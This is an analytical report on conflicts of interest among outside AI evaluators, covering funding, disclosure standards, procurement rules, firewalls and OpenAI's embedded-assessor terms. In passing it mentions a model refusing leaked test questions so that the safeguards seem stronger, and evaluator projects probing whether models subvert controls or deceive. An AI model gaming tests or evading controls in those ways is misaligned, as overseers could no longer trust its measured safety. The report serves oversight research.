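The small number of AI evaluators is another obstacle. Even if a government chose at random from the American institute's approved suppliers, it would probably get one that had worked for Anthropic. The evaluator would also know that the same developer might hire it again, whereas an auditor in Gujarat that upset one plant could find work at many others.

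Gujarat's regulator had much more power than an AI institute. It could close a plant that refused an audit and cut off its water and electricity. The main British and American AI tests are voluntary, so a developer that disliked a stricter system could decline to take part. The regulator also punished plants that far exceeded the pollution limit, which is probably why better audits led to less pollution. More honest AI testing would make people safer only if somebody acted on the results.

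Evidence about how payment affects Gujarat's auditors and credit rating agencies applies less directly to evaluators, such as METR, that take no money from developers. None of these studies measured what happens when an evaluator depends on a company for access instead of fees, so they don't establish that the effect is the same, or that it is zero.

The lesson about leaks probably applies best to AI, because it does not depend on how anyone measures danger. But a leak would be harder to notice there. The Australian tax office became suspicious because companies were finding ways around a new law. If a model refused leaked test questions, the government would probably take that as a sign of better safeguards.

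## What do evaluators disclose about their other clients?

Evaluators publish a fair amount about the money, jobs and shares that tie them to developers, but much less about their work for governments. The main shared rules are in AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators report conflicts of interest alongside their results. Some nonprofits publish more than it requires. However, an AI institute will usually have to ask a contractor which developers it is currently working for, and on what.

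### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published the AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR also contributed to the standard, so both organisations report on their own independence under rules they helped write.

Four parts of the standard deal with conflicts of interest:

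- **Control (2.2).** The "system provider", which is the developer of the system under test, must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Policy (2.3).** The evaluator must publish a conflict of interest policy for its independent evaluations, and follow it.
- **Disclosure (2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.
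- **Checklist.** The evaluator answers set questions, such as whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* describes the requirement in 2.3. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) sets out the other parts to criticise them.

Section 2.2 forbids control, which is narrower than forbidding payment. A developer that supplied most of a contractor's income might well control it financially, but one that paid a modest fee for a single test probably would not. Transluce designed its policy to fit AEF-1, and the policy allows it to accept payment for evaluations, so the standard presumably permits paid work if the evaluator discloses it.

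The clauses that Transluce and Bak-Coleman describe don't mention government clients. But under the general duty in 2.4, a contractor that applied AEF-1 when testing Claude for AISI would have to disclose any work for Anthropic, because that work is an obvious potential conflict. When testing Claude for Anthropic, the same contractor would have to disclose its AISI contract only if it considered the contract a potential conflict, and many contractors would consider it a qualification.

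AEF-1 also applies only to evaluators that adopt it. Deloitte's two main contracts with AISI began before the standard existed. A contractor on a secret government test may not publish a report that could include a checklist.

### The Forum's open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum proposed something stricter for embedded evaluators in its open letter of 18 September 2026. More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter when the Forum published it, and Transluce now counts more than 200 signatories. Staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio also signed, in a personal capacity, though their employers could gain work if developers followed the letter's advice.

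The letter's condition that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" applies to all frontier AI companies, not only the one where the evaluator is embedded. On a strict reading, Accenture's partnership with OpenAI would count against Accenture as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic. The letter does not define "significant", so an evaluator that sold a few days of red-teaming to another developer could argue that this was too small to matter.

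The letter also says that developers should not own or govern their embedded evaluators, or make payment depend on the evaluators' findings. It says evaluators should have full editorial control and protection from retaliation, including funding they can count on after an unflattering report. Under AEF-1's disclosure rules, readers would learn that an evaluator feared losing its funding, but secure funding would reduce that fear.

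Working for a government would not breach any of these conditions, so a nonprofit could take money from AISI, work inside Anthropic and still meet them all. The signatories wanted to protect evaluations from developers, and a government client probably helps by giving the evaluator another source of income. But AISI would still be relying on an evaluator that needs Anthropic's permission to do part of its work.

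### How Transluce and METR are funded

Transluce publishes unusually exact figures about its funding. In 2025, unconditional donations from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees made up 6% of its revenue, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32%. It received nothing from the companies themselves, and as of 3 November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations.

Employees of two frontier developers together provided 38% of Transluce's revenue. Much of their wealth may be in their employers' shares. If so, a finding that badly hurt Anthropic's value could also reduce how much some of Transluce's largest supporters could give. Transluce does not let funders control its findings, but its managers still know where this money came from.

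Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave the money. The 32% would therefore exclude someone who left Anthropic in March with a large shareholding and donated in April, as well as an investor who had never worked there.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction, so it would have had to refuse these donations. It uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the developers' models. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so a large enough supply could be worth millions of dollars. METR uses the tokens for research and does not sell them, but if the supply stopped, it would have to pay for them or do less research.

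METR also names its government clients on its website. AISI is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. Because two government bodies fund METR while developers give it access, it is a shared contractor in a stronger sense than its partnership with AISI alone would suggest. Disclosing this to both developers and governments goes beyond the AEF-1 clauses described above, although the page does not give the amounts.

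Commercial contractors sometimes disclose their other clients in their marketing. Irregular, for example, has advertised its work for both governments and frontier AI developers. Such advertisements are useful to anyone looking for conflicts of interest, but the contractor chooses which clients to mention and has no reason to add the fees, the dates or the names of staff who worked for both kinds of client. SecureBio has made a more formal commitment. The Forum's letter lists it, along with Transluce and METR, as an early adopter of AEF-1.

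### When confidentiality prevents disclosure

An evaluator may be unable to disclose its clients even if it wants to. A policy restricts knowledge of METR's work on unreleased models to the researchers directly involved. The same policy covers METR's dealings with developers, its policy work and its funding, though some of this information is public.

This protects developers from leaks, but it makes it harder for a government client to learn about an evaluator's other work. Suppose AISI were about to hire METR to test a new Google model and wanted to know whether METR was already testing an unreleased model for a competitor. Some of METR's own managers might not know, and those who did would presumably need the competitor's permission to tell AISI. AISI could learn from METR's website that METR works with Google DeepMind in general, which is roughly as much as the FDA knew about McKinsey's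 work for the drug industry.

The evaluator could instead tell the government that a conflict exists without naming the client, or decline the job. Either would protect the developer's secret. But officials can't easily assess a conflict without knowing who the client is, and repeated refusals would leave a government with few evaluators to choose from.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, is an example of serious disclosure by an evaluator. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR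 took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

METR relied heavily on judgment when it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Honest analysts could have chosen very different figures, so readers have good reason to ask about the analysts' interests.

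According to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's own disclosures, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, since the evaluator did not yet have the job. METR seems to have disclosed the talks even though that question did not require it.

As Bak-Coleman reports it, the disclosure doesn't say how much of the analysis the person involved in the talks did, which in a team this small could be a large part or very little. It also doesn't say whether the talks began before or after that person had reached a view. Anthropic was not yet publicly traded, so an offer might have included shares that could rise sharply in value.

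There is little sign that the talks softened METR's conclusions. Its companion review said that Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold, a finding the company probably did not welcome. But outsiders cannot tell whether the report would have been different without that evaluator.

### How METR reported the redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted evidence.

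METR put a notice at the top of the report saying that most of the evidence it had found most informative was redacted. A table further down listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and METR described other redactions where they occurred. Some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

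Readers know which conclusions to treat with care but cannot check them. A second evaluator might interpret ambiguous evidence differently, but could examine it only if Anthropic gave it access. When Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, it said evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risks that the company could not fully explain in public. Three weeks later, the public received most of the conclusions but little of the best evidence.

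The Forum's letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's stated reason, that the information could speed up other developers, arguably fits under intellectual property and perhaps public safety. Even a fairly strict list can therefore allow broad redactions.

METR has worked under terms that gave the developer more power over a review, though the developer used less of it. Anthropic could redact any part of METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), or veto its publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and in response to its comments METR made only minor wording changes, clarifications and some changes to its methodology.

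A statement that the developer did not use its veto reassures readers only about the review that contains it, because they would never see a review that a developer had vetoed. To find out whether any exist, they would need a list of every assessment the evaluator had begun, including unpublished ones.

Evaluators can also show how a developer's comments changed a report. After Anthropic responded to METR's criticism of its February risk report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended the original. Readers could see that METR had objected to Anthropic counting a missing survey response as a negative one, but still agreed with the company's conclusion that the risk was very low. If METR had published only the updated review, readers would have had to guess how much of it came from Anthropic.

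METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The most detailed criticism of the Forum came in two blog posts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 28 November, examined the Forum's twelve members and found that many shared staff and funders with AI companies. It described how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and employees move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, an AI standards group, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

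Bak-Coleman argues that independence depends on what a reasonable outsider would think, and points out that METR uses much the same test. METR's policy tells staff to describe a potential conflict in full in writing and ask whether a reasonable person who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman doubts that the public would trust a similar network of charities and evaluators if the companies sold oil or tobacco.

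That is a fair question about appearances, but a map of connections does not show how strong each one is. A job that someone left years ago should worry a reader less than a source that provides a third of this year's income. Bak-Coleman expected critics to reply that some donors had moved their shares into charities and that some former employees had sold theirs. He answered that the structure mattered more than any individual. But a donor who no longer owns the shares no longer has the most obvious reason to protect the company.

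People involved in the Forum's work responded to the post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. This led him to write the second post, on 3 December, in which he looked for loopholes in the standard.

#### Recent jobs and job offers

Bak-Coleman's best point is that the checklist's question covers only simultaneous employment. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or is about to join it, can truthfully answer "No". By comparison, the journal PNAS treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Besides METR's job talks, Bak-Coleman found a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI before working on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist omitted the earlier job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of an OpenAI model.

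The wording of the question supports this criticism, but the broader rule in 2.4 weakens it somewhat. A job offer from the developer is plainly a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, so an evaluator that hid one would probably breach the standard even if it answered that question correctly. Still, people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, so a question about the past four years and any current job talks would reveal more conflicts. Transluce's policy has a similar limit. Its staff must report potential conflicts of any kind, but the only people it promises to remove from an evaluation are those who work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it.

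#### Ties to competitors

Section 2.2 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but does not mention control by a competitor, so the text would allow OpenAI to control the evaluator that tests Anthropic. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, an AI company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has that stake, Section 2.4 would require Goodfire to disclose it. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

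This gap creates the opposite danger from the usual one, since an evaluator tied to a competitor has reason to be too harsh rather than too lenient. A developer would probably notice harsh treatment and complain, but it would find a leak of its secrets to a competitor harder to detect. American heart specialists have a rule for a similar problem. If a member of a panel that writes medical guidelines has ties to a company, they may discuss a product that competes with one of that company's, but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

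#### Relatives and friends

AEF-1 refers to shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives shares in an AI company to a sister and then evaluates that company. No specific question on the checklist would reveal this. Transluce's policy lists the same three relationships, so a sister's shares would not automatically disqualify someone from an evaluation there either.

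The general duty in 2.4 could again cover the sister, if the evaluator regarded her as a conflict of interest. It is harder to write a rule that covers friendships. METR volunteered that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which a checklist about shares would not have revealed. Gyges still finds this disclosure inadequate and proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

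#### Donors and future access

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The policies of Transluce and METR suggest that this is a real problem. Transluce reports the money it gets from developers' employees and METR refuses such money, but neither rule covers a donor who invests in a developer without working there.

Gyges describes an indirect financial link between METR and investors in Anthropic. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which had received money from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Even if this is wrong, readers of a METR report on Anthropic might reasonably want to know about the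 connection.

The last objection is that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. This is true, but it is hard to see how any disclosure standard could. Almost every outside evaluator wants future access, so disclosing this would not help readers tell evaluators apart.

### What AI institutes publish

The government contract notices for Irregular and Deloitte do not list the suppliers' other clients. METR discloses its connection with AISI on its website.

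Some governments have begun to work on rules for evaluators. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that they be as transparent as possible by default, so that others can judge the quality and limits of a test and repeat it where feasible. But someone could repeat a test without knowing who else had paid the person who designed it. The European Union's AI Office has addressed independence more directly. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the report of a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. The office has a stake in those standards because it pays METR for technical advice.

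An institute may have good reason not to publish a contractor's full client list, since the list could reveal which developer was about to release a model. The institute could more safely disclose that it asked for the list, and whether it kept anyone off the job as a result.

### Does disclosure change how evaluators behave?

Disclosure can change behaviour if it leads to a decision before the work starts. Under METR's test, staff imagine how a conflict would look in print. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Transluce has to remove anyone with a significant financial interest in the developer. Either evaluator may assign a different person because someone had to report a conflict.

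Disclosing a conflict of interest after the work is finished probably does much less. Gujarat's regulator knew that the plants chose and paid their own auditors, but false reports remained common until the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. Disclosure might lead some readers to read a report more closely and make them slightly more likely to catch a slanted finding, but it would not make the developer's future business less valuable to the evaluator.

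Readers also can't tell how much to adjust a finding for disclosed funding, or whether to adjust it at all. When they learn that 32% of Transluce's revenue came from Anthropic's employees, some will dismiss a Transluce finding about Claude and others will trust Transluce more for disclosing it.

If a government learns of a conflict early, it can bring in another contractor or have someone else re-mark the answers, which an ordinary reader cannot do. METR's staff finished their work at Anthropic on 29 October and published their report a week later, when it was too late to take the evaluator who had been in job talks off the team.

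## What do procurement rules require, and can a firewall cure the conflict?

American procurement rules require officials to look for interests that might conflict with a supplier's work for the government, and to deal with them before awarding the contract. British rules focus on the people doing the buying and less on a supplier's other clients. Under either system, a contractor with a conflict will often offer a firewall. A good firewall can keep a government's test questions from a developer, but it does little to change the contractor's wish to keep that developer as a client.

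### The American rules in 2026

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most purchases by the US government. Its *Subpart 9.5* (2026) sets rules on organisational conflicts of interest, meaning conflicts that belong to a whole firm. The rules aim to prevent "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment" and unfair competitive advantage.

The contracting officer, the official in charge of a purchase, must identify potential conflicts as early as possible and "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" the significant ones before awarding a contract. If that is impossible, the bidder loses the work unless the head of the agency, or someone acting for them, waives the rule in writing. The rules cover nonprofits as well as companies, and they list help with technical evaluations among the kinds of work most likely to cause a conflict.

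Contracting officers do not have to demand a full client list. The regulation directs them to look first in government files and other readily available sources, and to avoid "burdensome information requirements". For AI testing, those sources would include developers' system cards, though these are incomplete. An officer who wants more information can ask the bidder.

The government has been rewriting the whole FAR since 2025. Agencies adopted replacement texts, known as class deviations, before the formal rules were ready. The Commerce Department, which contains the American AI institute, brought in its full set on 15 January 2026, according to its *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (2025). The conflict rules hardly changed. A marked-up comparison by the law firm Schwabe, *Part 9* (2025), shows that the drafters mostly replaced "shall" with "must". The government proposed a formal version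 on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, but gave no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

A more substantial change to the rules is overdue. Congress passed a law in December 2022 after an outcry over a consultancy that had advised drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration at the same time, according to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*. The consultancy was evidently McKinsey. Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules* explains that the law ordered regulators to update their definitions of organisational conflicts of interest and provide examples. The deadline was the summer of 2024.

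Regulators published draft conflict-of-interest rules in January 2025 in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), but the Commerce Department's rewritten rules omit them and leave the subject to later policy. In June 2026 the government proposed further changes to the part where the new rules would go, but these were mainly stylistic, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Officials who hire a contractor that also works for AI developers are still using rules that predate the McKinsey scandal, four years after Congress acted.

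### Three types of conflict

Lawyers divide organisational conflicts of interest into biased ground rules, unequal access to information, and impaired objectivity. Subpart 9.5 covers all three problems but does not use these names. The Department of Defense traces the definitions to a 1995 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit office that also hears complaints from losing bidders.

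A biased ground rules conflict arises when a contractor helps write the terms of a competition that it or a related company could win. The regulation normally bars a firm from supplying equipment under a specification it drafted for the government. In AI testing, an evaluator might advise the American institute to require a scoring method for cyber tests that only the evaluator knows well, and then bid to run those tests. The usual cure is to keep the firm out of the later competition or have officials write the specification themselves.

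The biased ground rules conflict concerns competition for government contracts. A contractor that writes a threat model also sets ground rules of a kind, but the developer whose models the government will test is not bidding for anything, so the usual definition does not fit well. The worry is about the contractor's judgment, which makes the conflict closer to impaired objectivity.

A contractor has unequal access to information when it learns something on one government job that gives it an unfair advantage in winning another. For example, an evaluator that helped the institute manage its other suppliers might see their prices and methods. A contractor that gives the government advice or assistance and sees other companies' secrets must sign agreements with those companies to protect the information and use it only for its original purpose, and the contracting officer must obtain copies.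 If SecureBio tested an unreleased Google model for the American institute and needed Google's confidential documents, it would probably have to sign such an agreement with Google.

That clause protects companies' information but not the government's own test questions, which the institute would have to protect through secrecy law or confidentiality terms in the contract. A leak of those questions to a developer would also fall outside the usual definition of unequal access unless it gave someone an advantage in a government competition.

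Impaired objectivity is the type of conflict that matters most for shared contractors. It arises when a firm must give the government impartial advice on something that affects the firm's other interests. A contractor that tests Claude for a government while selling services to Anthropic is in roughly this position.

In the regulation's closest example, an agency that regulates an industry hires "Contractor X" to help develop a system for evaluating licence applications and to process them. Under the regulation, the agency should prohibit Contractor X from advising any of the applicants during the contract and "for a reasonable period thereafter". On the same principle, a firm that helped the American institute build and run its chemical and biological tests could not work for Anthropic at the same time. SecureBio, Signature Science and perhaps Deloitte would have to choose between the institute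 and Anthropic.

The comparison is not exact, because the American institute does not license models and developers take part voluntarily. A contractor could therefore argue that no application depends on its work. But the regulation's examples are only illustrations, and officers must use their judgment in cases the examples do not cover. The contractor's client still has a lot to lose, because an adverse result could lead it to delay a model.

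Which rules apply also depends on how the government obtains the work. Under the American institute's agreements with its five chemical and biological suppliers, officials can check for conflicts each time they place an order. Scale, by contrast, built the DualChem question set under a joint research agreement. Such agreements are generally not procurement contracts, so Subpart 9.5 probably did not apply.

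### Why a firewall does not restore objectivity

The 1995 decision *Aetna Government Health Plans* shows why the distinction between the types matters. The Defense Department hired a consultancy, Lewin-VHI, to help evaluate bids to manage health care for military families in California and Hawaii. The winning bidder, QualMed, planned to use a subcontractor with the same parent company as Lewin-VHI. Aetna and another losing bidder complained to the GAO.

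The GAO upheld the complaint because Lewin-VHI had helped to judge QualMed's bid while its parent company stood to earn money if QualMed won. The losing bidders did not have to prove that anyone at Lewin-VHI had favoured QualMed, because the group's financial interest was enough to prevent the firm from giving the government impartial advice.

Lewin-VHI's staff could have worked in a separate building from the subcontractor's staff, with separate files and a ban on discussing the bids. Such a firewall would have addressed any worry about staff passing confidential details of rival bids to the subcontractor. But the parent company would have gained just as much from a QualMed victory, and Lewin-VHI's managers would still have answered to it. The GAO has followed this reasoning in later decisions, accepting firewalls as a remedy for unequal access to information but generally rejecting them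 for impaired objectivity, because the interest belongs to the organisation.

A shared contractor such as Deloitte is in a somewhat different position because its client, Anthropic, is not part of the same corporate group. Deloitte would gain from a good test result only indirectly, by keeping Anthropic's business. It could argue that this interest is too weak to matter, and a complaint to the GAO needs hard facts, not just suspicion. Faculty would find that argument harder to make because its parent company sells services based on Anthropic's models.

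A firewall may still help a little. A grader who has never heard of the firm's work for Anthropic has no reason to protect that business. At a firm as large as Deloitte, many employees probably do not know most of its other clients. But the managers who decide on bonuses and promotions do know, and a grader can learn about a well-publicised client from a newspaper.

The GAO has accepted some remedies that keep the conflicted firm from making judgments on the sensitive task. An independent subcontractor that reports directly to the agency can do the task instead, or the agency's own staff can. A contractor with ties to Anthropic could test models from Google and OpenAI and leave Claude to someone else. A replacement would be hard to find in biology, where Anthropic's system card names most of the obvious candidates.

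Regulators have disagreed about how strict to be. A rule they proposed in 2011 would have let agencies accept a risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver. They withdrew it in 2021, but it foreshadowed many of the main changes in the 2025 proposal, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025). One argument for flexibility is that biased advice mainly harms the government that chose to accept the risk, while unequal access harms rival bidders, who never agreed to it. That argument is weaker for safety tests, because the public would also suffer if a contractor missed a dangerous ability.

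The GAO is also unlikely to hear many cases about AI testing. In general, only a company that bid for a contract, or could have bid, can complain about who won it. Most evaluators have ties to developers, so a losing bidder may not want to argue that such ties disqualify a supplier.

### British duties to identify, mitigate and record

The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect on 24 February 2025, requires public bodies to take all reasonable steps to identify conflicts of interest in a purchase and to keep them under review. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that no conflict gives a supplier an unfair advantage or disadvantage. If they cannot prevent an unfair advantage, they must exclude the supplier from the competition.

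Officials have to record this work in a "conflicts assessment" before they publish a tender. They must list the conflicts they found and what they did about them, and update the assessment when things change. If a reasonable person might wrongly suspect a conflict, officials must also record how they will show that there is none. The assessment usually stays private, but the buyer has to confirm in certain public notices that it exists.

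These duties are less useful against conflicts at shared contractors than they sound. The Act covers conflicts among people who act for the buyer, including ministers, officials and outside advisers who influence a purchase. An AISI official who owned shares in Faculty would have such a conflict when AISI considered hiring the company, but Faculty's work for Anthropic would not by itself create one. The duty to mitigate also concerns fairness between suppliers, and a contractor that marks Claude too generously has not obviously treated another supplier unfairly.

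The Act could matter more when a contractor helps AISI choose other contractors, as its strategic business partner was meant to do. Such a firm influences the institute's purchases, so officials would have to examine its interests as they would their own staff's.

The older Public Contracts Regulations 2015 governed AISI's 2024 contracts and its larger contract with Deloitte, which began two weeks before the new Act took effect. Those regulations also concentrated on the buyer's staff, and required public bodies to prevent, identify and remedy conflicts that might distort competition. Another provision, better suited to AI testing, let the buyer treat a bidder as lacking the necessary professional abilities if it had conflicting interests that might harm its performance of the contract. AISI could therefore have rejected a bidder because of its work for a developer, although nothing obliged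 it to.

The contract itself may include further terms that affect a supplier's other clients. A published example is *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), in which AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, hired RAND Europe for six months to monitor the use and risks of AI in critical national infrastructure. The work did not involve testing models. The order form lists no special terms, but it incorporates the government's standard Core Terms, which require the supplier to act to keep itself and its staff out of actual or potential conflicts of interest and to promptly report any that arise. The buyer can then end the contract immediately or take other steps.

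This clause is broader than the Act because it covers the supplier's own interests for as long as the contract lasts. If a contractor on the same terms began working for Anthropic halfway through an AISI job, it would probably have to tell AISI. The outcome would depend largely on whether officials regarded the new work as a conflict, and the contractor might reasonably argue that AISI had hired it for its experience with developers. The public would probably not see that discussion. The RAND Europe agreement treats the supplier's technical bid as commercially sensitive, so a list of other clients in such a bid could stay secret too.

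### How to build a firewall

Suppose a contractor writes and grades biology tests for AISI while helping Anthropic test Claude. A workable firewall would need roughly these steps.

1. The contractor names two separate teams before work starts, including graders and subcontractors, and AISI approves the members of its team. Nobody works for both clients.
2. Each team has its own accounts, storage and computers. The AISI team ideally works on government systems, so that the contractor's ordinary technical staff cannot open its files.
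3. AISI keeps the only copy of the final test. The contractor writes more questions than AISI needs, hands them over and deletes its own copies. AISI then chooses a random selection and adds questions from other sources.
4. The leader of the AISI team reports findings directly to AISI, without first clearing them with the manager responsible for Anthropic's business. That manager also has no say in the team's pay or promotion.
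5. Anyone who leaves the AISI team waits for an agreed period, perhaps a year, before working for a developer on the same kind of risk. The same wait applies to people who move from a developer's team to AISI's.
6. The systems record who opens each file. AISI keeps a copy of this log, so the contractor cannot quietly change it.
7. An outside inspector chosen by AISI checks the logs, interviews staff and has another expert re-mark a sample of the answers.

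Most of these steps protect information. AISI's random selection, for example, limits the damage if a question writer leaks questions. If the contractor writes 1,200 questions and AISI uses 600 of them, a leak of 60 would reveal about 30 that are on the test, and the developer would not know which 30. Separate systems also limit the effects of accidents. Irregular ran several developers' models in the same testing environment, which is one reason a single fault there could affect more than one company.

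The reporting lines and the re-marking do most for objectivity, because they make it harder for a manager to soften a finding and easier for AISI to notice generous marks. Logs and inspections matter too, because promises alone did not restrain McKinsey or PwC Australia. But even with every step in place, the contractor still profits from keeping Anthropic happy.

A firm with few specialists would struggle to meet these conditions. For example, an evaluator with eight biologists might need four to write, check and grade questions for the AISI job and three for the Anthropic job. That would leave one to cover illness or review both teams' work, and reviewing both would break the firewall.

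Cooling-off periods make the problem worse. If the AISI job ends after six months, its four biologists cannot work for a developer for another year. If each biologist costs the firm £100,000 a year and there is no other suitable work, the wait could cost £400,000, nearly as much as AISI agreed to pay Pattern Labs for its entire second contract. The firm would have to charge the government much more or refuse one of the clients.

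A small firm's leaders also tend to know about all of its projects. The chief scientist may be the company's best virologist and the person both clients wanted to hire. Storing the clients' files separately doesn't stop that person from remembering AISI's threat model when Anthropic asks for advice the following month. Deloitte has enough staff to separate its teams more convincingly, but it too may have few people who understand both virology and AI.

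### OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI published its own protocols for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside evaluators that will work inside the company. The protocols, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, cover a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, disputes, conversations with employees and publication.

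The four evaluators have different jobs. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks, from early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar problems.

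Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices on devices that OpenAI provides. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

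Transluce controls what its report says, subject to two main limits. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives a complete version and can hear disputes about access or redactions.

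Apollo Research's agreement gives OpenAI a similar right to request redactions, but OpenAI cannot request one simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently, according to its statement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

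In September, OpenAI listed seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that an attacker could use, but there is less reason to delay a finding that OpenAI's internal tests are poor.

Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods help more here than in many evaluation agreements, because these evaluators' staff may move to other AI companies. A cooling-off period could keep someone from taking OpenAI's secrets straight to a competitor. If it also covered jobs at OpenAI, it would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, a problem raised by METR's job talks with Anthropic. It would not affect an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

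Goodfire shows the limits of such terms. Mowshowitz writes that its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But a firm has an unusually large financial interest in its relationship with a client that recently tried to buy it, and rules about individual employees would not remove that interest.

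### What the critics want

Critics have mostly complained about how little the assessors can see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the November terms are much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

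Apollo Research can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An employee who wanted to warn an evaluator about a manager's decision might well stay silent if OpenAI had to be told first.

The evaluators are open about the limits of their access. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires employee-level access, so its pilot falls short of its own standard. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators and was glad the work was happening, but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

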